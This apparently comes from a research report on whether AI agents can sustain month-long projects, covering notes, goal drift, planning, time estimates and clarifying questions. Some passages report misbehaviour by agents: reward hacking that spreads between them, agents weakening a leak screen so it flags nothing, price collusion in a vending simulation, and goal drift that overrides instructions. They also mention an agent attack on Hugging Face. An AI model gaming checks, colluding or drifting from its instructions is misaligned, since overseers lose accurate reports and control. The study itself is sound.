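Developers are trying to train models to write better summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) makes summarising part of the training task, so that the model practises continuing from its own summaries. But *RECAP* (2026) points out that one summary may affect many later actions and summaries before anything goes wrong, so the final result reveals little about which summary was at fault. *RECAP* therefore also rewards summaries directly when they lead the model to act as it would have with the full history. If that comparison covers only the next stretch of work, it would give little credit for keeping a remark that matters two weeks later.

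### Files, version history and handover notes

An agent can reuse work saved in files without relying on a summary. For the coding tasks, Chen and colleagues also tested agents that had the half-finished code but no history or summary, and agents that had to start again from nothing. All the agents were limited to the number of actions left in the original run.

| Point at which the history disappeared | Original code, no summary | Half-finished code, no summary | Half-finished code and summary |
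|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% of the way | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% of the way | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

Early on, the summary added nothing to what an agent could learn from the code. Later it added about 14 percentage points, probably because by then there were decisions, rejected alternatives and unfinished steps that the code didn't show.

In the training-set project, a new agent could learn the common format from the converters. It could use version history, a dated record of every change, to see when each converter had changed and to restore an earlier version. But it could not learn from either source why a simpler format had been rejected, unless an earlier agent had written down the reason.

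Harnesses therefore make agents keep records. AI Engineer (2026), a write-up of a talk by Anthropic staff, describes an agent that takes a short request, such as building a copy of Slack, and creates a list of features, a progress file, a repository with version history and a start-up script. The list also records which features pass their tests. For the training set, the list might include "convert dataset nine" and "run the leak screen". An agent writes the list at the start, before it has learned about the old name, so a later session that treats the list as complete could tick every item and still miss the problem.

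A harness can also clear the context window and hand the work to a fresh agent with a note on the current state and the next steps. Anthropic found this essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its context limit, even when the harness summarised its history. A fresh agent starts far from that limit, but it depends entirely on the note. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer finished early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". Some apparent memory problems are therefore specific to one model and may not occur in its successor.

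*Scaling Managed Agents* also describes storing a complete log of the session outside the context window, so that nothing is lost and the agent can fetch any part of it. If the agent searched this log for the name of every test set before writing the leak screen, it would probably find the colleague's remark. But it would have to think of searching, and the remark would have to contain one of its search terms.

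All of these methods leave the model unchanged. An engineer who spends a month on a pipeline gets better at working on it, partly in ways that are hard to write down, such as a feel for which datasets cause trouble. A model could do the same if developers kept training it during the project. It would keep what it learned no matter how many times its earlier work was summarized, but people couldn't read or correct that knowledge as they can a note, and new training can damage old skills.

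Anthropic says it has tried something in between, a process called "dreaming" in which Claude organises its memory and corrects mistakes in it. There is still little evidence on how much agents gain from experience. In the previous section's experiment with repeated tasks, written lessons helped, but agents still solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks every time. Whether training could enable agents to really learn on the job is a separate question.

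### When the instructions are still in view

An agent can also drift from its goal while it still has the instructions that set it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news stories urged a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks that fit the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2, and the maximum was 1.

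When the instructions stated the goal only briefly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. More forceful instructions nearly eliminated the drift. Agents had more trouble returning to the original goal after pursuing a temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps on a temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones.

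To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. The agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. Drift rose when the researchers filled the history with examples of meaningless replies, which suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, but the explanation fits the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

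Newer models drift less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, which showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version with a change of goal.

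Most of the other models in the harder version identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. An agent building the training set could fail similarly by checking every new dataset for the old name but never going back to those it had already converted. This is a risk when one agent hands work to another, especially if the harness passes on the full history rather than a short note.

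*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to everyday programming. Three small models each worked through 12 requests in a codebase, with an instruction to favour one value over another. The code included comments with arguments against the instruction. When instructed to put speed ahead of repeated security checks, GPT-5 mini disobeyed in every run by the ninth request, but it mostly complied when instructed to put security first.

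Better notes would not have helped, because the instruction was in the model's prompt throughout. A superhuman coder would have to follow a company's odd but deliberate choices for weeks, in codebases full of old comments that recommend something else. The extra security checks were therefore a failure, even though an engineer might approve of them. The models were not among the strongest even of their time, so the result shows a kind of failure to test for, but not how often it happens now.

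An agent may also stick to its goal but put too little effort into it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) defines goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. To separate effort from ability, the paper compares what a model achieves on a larger task with what its measured abilities should allow. For example, if an agent finds 95% of leaked questions when that is its only job, but 70% when it is one of 20 chores, the 25-point gap reflects a lack of effort rather than skill. Across four tasks, most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

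A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that an agent coped well with intermediate goals and with changes that didn't affect a task's difficulty, but was distracted by irrelevant details that looked like goals. A real project has many details like these, such as a colleague's unrelated request or an old to-do list in the repository.

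### A simulated year in business

The best-known test of persistence is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the vending-machine simulation from the previous section. Backlund and Petersson chose this business because each part of the job is simple. If a model can order stock and set prices on the first day but does both badly after several months, the likely problem is keeping its work coherent over time.

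A second version, from the testing company Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, and the best models earn only a small fraction of that.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a competitive version reported in August 2026, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but Claude Opus 5 had to share its market with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, so the comparison is unfair to it. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below that price.

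A low balance is also weak evidence of a poor memory. An agent could remember everything for a year and still set bad prices, and Andon Labs has attributed part of the gap to analytical skill rather than coherence. *AutoVend* (2026) argues more generally that it is hard to tell from final outcomes why an agent succeeded or failed. It tracks separate parts of the job across several sites and over time. For month-long coding, the collapses in the original simulation are still the more worrying result.

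### Do agents fail the same way each time?

If an agent had settled on a wrong goal, we would expect it to fail in much the same way on every attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models at least 30 times on each problem and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in an agent's average result, and variance is how much individual attempts differ from that average. Suppose a program has four tests and the agent fails exactly one on every attempt. If it always fails the same test, all the error is bias. If it fails each test equally often, the average error is the same, but three quarters of it is variance.

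The share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder problems take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts succeeded about as often, but their failures were less consistent.

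This is partly encouraging, because a second attempt is more useful if it is likely to fail differently. When the researchers averaged several answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They doubt averaging would work for agents acting in the world, which often can't undo their actions. Retrying is easier in software, where an agent can restore an earlier version.

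The experiments are weak evidence about how agents fail in the third week of a project, because they used models from 2025 on problems that were far shorter than a month and had a known right answer. They also measured variance as a share of errors, so a better model can make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of them are inconsistent.

### When the score replaces the goal

Some agents consistently pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent asked to produce a clean dataset might loosen the leak screen until it flags nothing. The agent still remembers and understands its instructions, but it is now trying to produce a clean report instead of clean data, and better memory would only help it do that for longer.

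Impossible tasks make AI agents more likely to cheat. According to Redwood Research, many of the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had started looking for ways to cheat after receiving tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could see a record of their teammates' work. In the main experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

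Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show how easily cheating spreads rather than how often it starts.

In these cases, a shared record of the work is part of the problem. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which agents learned a cheat from a library of accepted solutions. One agent had saved the method in its own memory for future runs.

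Handing work over to a fresh agent can make repeated cheating less likely. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents with no such history. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. A good handover note for the training-set project would therefore record how the leak screen reached its result, so that the next agent could question it.

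### Are good notes enough?

On one view, persistence is mainly an engineering problem, and developers have largely solved it. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a person can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a single data file. Osmani thinks most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes the same pattern recoverable, secure and easy to monitor. The results above give this view some support. Half-finished code preserves much of a project's progress, repeating a few words helps keep a standing rule in effect, and newer models stay on task under pressures that made older ones drift.

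The opposing view is that agents need lasting memory and the ability to learn on the job. An agent that writes summaries or notes must decide what to keep, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to know what later steps will need. An agent that starts each session from notes is also in much the same position as the newcomers METR hires to measure how long its tasks take. If specialists are up to ten times as fast as these newcomers, familiarity with a project makes work much faster, and engineers don't get most of that familiarity from handover notes.

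An agent's ability to keep to one goal through notes probably depends less on storage space than on whether it writes down the remarks and doubts that matter and looks for them later when they are needed. A million-token window holds far more than a good engineer would write about a month's work. Models could get better at taking and using notes without any lasting change to the model during a project, so notes may well be enough for a single month-long task.

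Matching a company's best engineer is harder, because that person starts the project with years of experience with the company's systems. Giving an agent several month-long projects in the same codebase could test whether notes can replace such experience. If it completed the fifth no faster than the first, despite having all its notes, that would be strong evidence that it needed to learn in some other way.

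## Can it plan a project and manage its time and budget?

AI agents can break a large project into pieces, and some can keep to a time limit of several hours. They are worse at making the pieces fit together when several agents build them, at predicting how long their own work will take, and at noticing that a plan has failed while there is still time to change it. On at least one open-ended research problem, giving agents more time improved their results much less than spending the same money on people would have.

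### The parts of planning

In the training-set project, breaking up the work means turning two sentences into separate jobs. Ordering the jobs means seeing that someone must settle the common format before anyone can finish a converter, but work on the leak screen can go on alongside the converters.

The agent also has to choose what to try first. Suppose one group's data is ten times as large as anyone else's and nobody knows what state it is in. A good engineer would look at it on the first day, because that dataset is the most likely to change the plan, even though the smaller ones would give quicker progress.

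Sometimes the plan fails. If the first weekend run on the cluster gets through only half the data, three runs are no longer enough for a full pass and a correction. On Monday, the engineer should cut the dataset or ask for more machine time, rather than hope the next run goes faster. The engineer also has to stop at some point, because removing the last near-duplicates could take another week and make no difference to the next model.

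Good experiments have tested how agents divide work, keep track of time and give up, but there is much less evidence on how well they choose what to try first.

### How agents work in teams

A harness can start hundreds of agents at once, so dividing the work among them is often the fastest way to finish a large project. In the experiments that produced Cursor's browser, the agents at first coordinated as equals. According to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026), this failed because the agents avoided risky work and delayed each other with locks, which let only one agent use something at a time.

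Cursor then gave the agents different roles. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) explains that planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Cursor found that hundreds of agents could make real progress on one codebase for weeks. But some agents ran far too long, and the system needed periodic fresh starts because agents drifted or fixated on one approach.

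Other teams add reviewers, as the Bun port did. Every team also has to merge its changes. Ordinary version-control software can combine changes to different parts of the code, and it reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same lines. But it doesn't check whether changes that merge cleanly will work together.

### Could many short tasks add up to a long one?

In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that agents may be able to do very large projects without very long time horizons. A one-hour task, such as fixing a failing test, is hard to split among people because each step depends on the one before. A day-long task, such as writing a simple browser game, has separate parts, but they keep affecting one another. On a month-long project, even an engineer working alone may benefit from writing a design document and splitting the work into tickets,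 and several engineers could build the parts in parallel. Cotra therefore suspects that many large software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

If that is right, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Some would spend their time assigning work, and all would keep records good enough that none would have to understand the whole project. Human teams rarely keep records that good because it takes too long, but agents are cheap and very patient. Redwood Research estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. At that price, agents could spend ten times as much on tracking and documentation as on the work itself and still cost about a third as much as people.

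Cotra doubts that splitting a project into tickets for agents would fully work, because people working on one benefit from an understanding of the whole that the tickets don't capture. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for agents without that understanding to finish it might be a two-month task. Agents would still need to be able to handle long tasks to do that planning.

Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large human team would need, instead of the hours one person would need. Counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina* might take one person ten hours, but 300 people could do it in a minute or two if each took a page or so. The training-set project can only partly be split up this way. A team might spend three days settling the format, two days writing the converters and the leak screen in parallel, and a final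 week on the full run and the trial model, for a total of ten working days instead of 20.

If team time is the better measure, horizons measured in one person's hours should start to grow faster than exponentially once tasks are long enough to divide among several people. METR's November results show no such acceleration, but METR deliberately chooses tasks that are hard to divide, so they are a poor test of this prediction. The large ports fit Cunningham's idea better. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's latest figure is about a work week, but the guess may have been closer than that figure suggests, because some of METR's new tasks are more open-ended.

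### What agents cannot divide

The classic objection to large teams is Brooks's law, the software engineer Fred Brooks's claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows roughly with the square of the team's size, from six in a team of four to 120 in a team of 16.

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) tested how communication grows with team size, using teams of up to 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents in 1,902 runs on small programming tasks. On one kind of task, doubling the team nearly quadrupled the messages, as Brooks would have expected, but most of the growth came from a single round of introductions near the start. On the longest task, teams of eight and 16 both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams mostly wrote to everyone at once. Making agents share information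 through files cut their output by 42% on a task with many messages, but raised it by 10% on one where they already used files. Communication is therefore a smaller problem for agents than Brooks's law suggests.

Shared decisions are a bigger problem. In one task, agents had to calculate invoices in eight steps. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step each, failed all ten. Every failure was about whether to round the figures at each step or once at the end. The instructions for the last two steps together implied the correct answer, but in the largest teams different agents had those instructions. Those teams discussed rounding in every run but never agreed. In the training-set project, the converters and the leak screen could be similarly inconsistent about whether to compare code with or without its comments.

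Telling one agent that it was the coordinator did not reliably improve results. The coordinator had only the title and saw no more of the task than its teammates did, so this isn't a fair test of Cursor's planners.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that fuller view matters. It used pairs of requests for the same code. Some pairs conflicted. For example, one user wanted sorting to ignore capital letters and another wanted descending order, and the obvious edit for each replaced the same line. Other pairs required code that worked together, as when one agent writes a function and another writes the code that uses it. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests on 85 pairs.

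| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Connected requests | Token cost on conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.0 |
| One agent with both requests, which hands each to a helper | 58% | 77% | 1.6 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.2 |
| Two agents at once, free to send messages | 20% | 63% | 1.4 |
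| Two agents at once, told to agree on each change first (best version) | 32% | 77% | 2.2 |

Letting agents talk helped much less than giving one agent both requests or making the second agent wait for the first. In the parallel runs that failed on conflicting requests, each agent's work usually passed its own tests, but the two pieces could not be combined. When each agent could see its own tests while it worked, 38% of the conflicting pairs succeeded, compared with 98% for a single agent that could see both sets. The tests that made the projects of 2026 possible therefore help much less when each agent has only its own.

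Earlier in the year, *CooperBench* (2026) found that pairs of agents succeeded 30% less often on average than one agent doing both jobs. Mediratta and colleagues chose cases that were hard to reconcile, so the 16% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. But a company with superhuman coders would constantly have this problem. With 100 researchers and 3,000 agents, many agents would be changing the same code for people who had not spoken to each other, and they could not all wait their turn.

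Work that can't be divided also limits speed. If a share s of a project has to happen in sequence and n agents can split the rest perfectly, the team is faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a fifth of the work has to be done in sequence, adding agents can make the project at most five times as fast. A superhuman coder has to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer, so its individual agents would need to be at least six times as fast on the sequential part. If they were ten times as fast, a team of six would be enough, assuming coordination took no time.

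### Do agents know how long things take?

Early experiments suggested that models had almost no ability to judge their own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked models to predict how many seconds they would need for 68 short tasks. The median estimate was six times too high for GPT-5 and nearly four times too high for GPT-4o. On jobs with several steps, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten, and GPT-4o estimated afterwards that ten-minute jobs had taken 30 seconds. A model has no internal clock, and its speed depends on hardware it has no information about.

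Coding agents can read a clock, and their tools leave timestamps in the text. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three recent agents on 222 tasks. In one experiment, they told each agent to keep working for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. In another, they asked for a forecast of how long the work would take and compared it with the length of a run that had no time limit. A typical miss of 2 in the table means the working time or forecast was twice or half what it should have been.

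| Model | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | Typical miss in forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12 times | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5 times | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times | 2.6 |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to take. That is often sensible, since a user with a simple question would rather have the answer early. It followed time requests much better on open-ended work, where there is always something to improve. But when given the shortest time request for a task, it ran over 79% of the time and typically took 1.8 times as long as requested, which could matter a great deal when other people are waiting.

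A model can finish on time without using the time well. GPT-6 Astra finished 49 of the reviewed practical tasks on time. Near the end of those runs, it was still doing useful work in 11, rechecking earlier work in 24, and in 14 it had apparently finished and was waiting for the time to run out. For all three models, requesting the longest working time produced a better score than requesting the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks. Many of the tasks were too short to need the extra time, and only four had requests of more than 8.3 hours, so this is weak evidence about projects that last for weeks.

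Agents can easily judge how much time has passed when they have timestamps or other clues. When asked how long a finished run had taken, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by 7%. When the researchers removed those clues, it was typically off by a factor of five. A harness can therefore solve this problem by showing the time, and it could also enforce a deadline. A harness can't fix an agent's forecasts of how long work will take as easily. An agent whose estimate for each job is off by a factor of three can't tell whether the converters will be ready for the weekend run.

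### Noticing that a plan has failed

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents know how much of a budget they still need. They recorded five models working on puzzles, web searches, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model and, at every turn, asked it to give a range for how much more of the budget it would need or declare the task impossible. On the software bugs, the most accurate model's ranges contained the true figure only 44% of the time.

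All the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, whereas the forecasts of time were mostly too high. These results are compatible, because an agent can underestimate how fast it works and overestimate how close it is to finishing. The two experiments also tested different models.

In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly recognised failure only in the last fifth of the budget. On a month-long project, that would leave four working days to save the project.

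Stopping a run the first time the model called success impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This rule would be riskier on a long project. In successful runs, the models wrongly called success impossible at 2.2% to 6.6% of the points where they were asked. If an agent checked once a day for 20 days and its mistakes were independent, it would abandon a project that would have succeeded 36% to 74% of the time. Such a warning would be more useful as a reason to review the plan or ask a person than as a reason to quit.

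### What does more effort buy?

Agents that plan well should keep making progress as they spend more. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human experts improve something by the same amount. The experts give better value than the agent on larger budgets and worse value on smaller ones.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Many of the gains came from small changes to the training method, much like those engineers make at AI companies.

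To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six records that together cut the training time by 9.8%, or around 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record. The model's estimates for those six were too low, so METR corrected for this. The corrected estimates for records since January 2025 came to about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost had stayed surprisingly stable while the training time halved.

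Six models then started from record 78, which took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 graphics processors for experiments. METR reran the apparent improvements many times, because training times vary by chance. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a total gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 came second with about 1%.

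A horizon of $3,300 means that Opus 4.8 and the human experts would each have gained about 1.3% for that money. By $10,000, the experts would have gained 4%, while Opus 4.8 had added only about 0.2 percentage points to its first 1.3%. An expert works 22 hours for $3,300. A full work-month would cost $24,000 and, at the experts' rate of improvement, bring a gain of nearly 10%.

According to METR, running an agent again mostly finds the improvements that the first run found, whereas people can find improvements that agents can't. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to accept, but that these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speedup. Some of the other ideas were tricks that worked only at the exact finishing line.

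The agents also spent their budgets differently from people. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, or $7,000 to $9,000 of a $10,000 budget. Each of the two contributors had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. The harness gave the agents constant access to the processors, which encouraged waste, but METR thinks a cheaper setup would not have raised the maximum gain. The agents also often declared themselves finished before they had tried very hard, so they needed nudges to continue.

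The exact horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1% gain costs people. If it costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The true cost is probably above $2,500, because the estimate leaves out some 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas. An earlier agent had also contributed to the starting record, so some of the easy gains may already have been taken. The levelling off is more certain than the dollar figures, because it doesn't depend on the estimate of human costs.

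The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test the newest models of the time. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives results for several of them on a related contest to reduce the number of training steps. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in a day and 2,726 after 8.7 days, which closed 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39% in three days, and GPT-5.5 closed 8% in about a day.

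These results can't be converted into expenditure horizons without knowing how much each step costs when people do it. Catching up with a record is also easier than beating it, especially if a model has read how people set it. METR found that models could name past improvements in the main contest, so it started its test from such a recent record. Even so, Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, so it kept finding improvements for much longer than the models in METR's test. If agents' gains no longer shrank faster than people's, the two lines would never cross and there would be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

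## Can it work from a vague description of what is wanted?

AI agents can work from a vague description, but much less reliably than from a complete one. The goal in the NanoGPT contest was a single number that anyone could measure, but requests inside an AI company are often more like the two-sentence request in the training-set project. Lifland and Jurkovic's third milestone requires agents to handle projects described that loosely. Agents make up much of the difference when they can ask questions, but they often ask too few, ask too late or don't ask at all.

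### What the request leaves out

The two-sentence message doesn't give the purpose of the data. The failed attempts and error messages in the groups' records are valuable if the next model has to fix bugs, but clutter if it only has to write finished programs. The message also doesn't limit the dataset's size or whose code it may include. It doesn't settle which users' needs come first, either. The group with the largest dataset may want to keep all of it, while the engineers who run the training want something they can process in a weekend. Conditions can also change during the month. If the company adopts a new test set in week three, the ban on test questions then covers material that the agent has already approved.

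The sender could fill some of these gaps in a minute, but may not know about others. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user whose online checkout keeps timing out asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The records show that most of the timed-out payments actually went through, so an agent that does exactly as it is told will charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this either, so the agent has to read the records rather than ask.

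Liu and colleagues also analysed 100 sessions between real users and coding agents, and found that 56% of first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Agents could have used the project itself to infer about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

### One wrong assumption on the first day

Suppose the agent building the training set assumes that the next model only has to write finished programs, so it designs a common format that drops the failed attempts. The converters pass every test, as they did with the earlier format that didn't record where examples came from. Nobody notices the problem until week four, when the trial model writes good code and the head of the team asks where the debugging records are. The agent then has to redo the converters, screen material it has never examined, and use another weekend run on the cluster.

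*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how much unnoticed mistakes harm later work. Ten coding agents were each given chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the previous one's code, and they continued even when hidden tests had failed. Agents working on top of an unnoticed mistake failed the next request about twice as often. They also failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started the same request from the human developers' code. Later work fixed only 14% to 33% of the failed tests.

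These requests were detailed, so most of the mistakes were presumably bugs rather than misreadings of what the user wanted. A misreading is probably harder to find, because the agent writes its own tests based on the same misreading.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

An agent should ask when a question costs less than the rework it can expect to avoid. If c is the cost of asking, q the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, and r the rework that a wrong assumption would cause, it should ask when

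c < q × r

Suppose asking the head of the team a question takes up the equivalent of an hour of engineering work, including the interruption. If there is a 20% chance that the agent has misjudged the purpose of the data, and correcting this in week four would take 60 hours, the expected rework is 12 hours, so the agent should ask. If there is a 50% chance that the team would prefer different file names, but renaming the files takes ten minutes, the agent should choose names and mention them in its notes.

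Answers to clarifying questions lose value as the work goes on. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose that an answer is worth at most its initial value multiplied by the share of the work so far that doesn't depend on the missing information. If three quarters of the work done by the end of week two depends on the purpose of the data, an answer that was worth 12 hours on the first day is now worth at most three.

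In an experiment to measure the effect, agents started with incomplete tasks and received the missing information partway through. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on one set of tasks.

| When the agent got the missing information | Goal was missing | Source of data was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
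| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal after 70% of the work was no better than never learning it. But these tasks took only 6 to 20 actions and the samples were small, so we can't infer from the table how many days into a month-long project an agent can wait to ask. Late answers helped more in code repair, where agents that learned a missing rule after 90% of the work succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it.

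Gulati and colleagues let three models from 2025 decide for themselves whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Questions would be a bigger burden at the speed of a superhuman coder. If each researcher had 30 agents, and each agent finished a month-long project in five hours and twenty minutes and asked three questions along the way, the researcher would get a question about every three and a half minutes. An agent that waited an hour for an answer would lose nearly a fifth of its working time. Agents this fast would have to find out most things for themselves, or work on something else while they waited.

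### How much do questions recover?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real problem reports from software projects, along with shortened versions from which a language model had removed much of the detail. Agents got the full report, the shortened one, or the shortened one plus a simulated user who could answer questions from the full version. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of its success rate on the full reports. Two older open models reached less than 60% of theirs.

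Without encouragement, the models almost never asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the shortened reports when the instructions merely allowed questions, and none on 18% when questions were described as critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either instruction. When required to ask, it asked six questions on average and got about as much information as Claude Sonnet 4 did from four. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

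*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering can write better code from complete requirements, but are not much better at asking about incomplete ones. Asking more often doesn't necessarily lead to better code. In *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 asked the user something on 55% of turns and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19%, yet each passed about 52% of the tests for new features.

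The kind of user made a much larger difference. Across 13 models, agents passed 78.5% of these tests with a simulated software architect as the user, but only 23% on the same tasks with a simulated user who couldn't code. Researchers at AI companies are more like the architect, so results with users who can't code overstate the problem for a superhuman coder working with those researchers.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a whole project. It adapted 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. At $50 an hour, that is at least two weeks of work, although the adapted versions left out client accounts and deployment. The agent could question a simulated client without limit, and then had to build the software alone. It passed only if the software met every requirement tested.

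GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, completed 6% of the projects without asking questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Asking questions therefore recovered about three fifths of the loss from starting with incomplete requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% after asking questions. It met 88.5% of the individual requirements, but each project had about five, and missing one was enough to fail. A month-long project would probably have many more requirements.

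On average, the models stopped asking questions when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements. But when Luna could also ask questions while coding, its success rate fell from 49% to 26%. Li and colleagues suspect that agents confused outdated assumptions with current requirements. They tested this on only two models, both cheap, so stronger models may do better. Asking questions while coding matters for month-long projects because nobody can think of every question on the first day.

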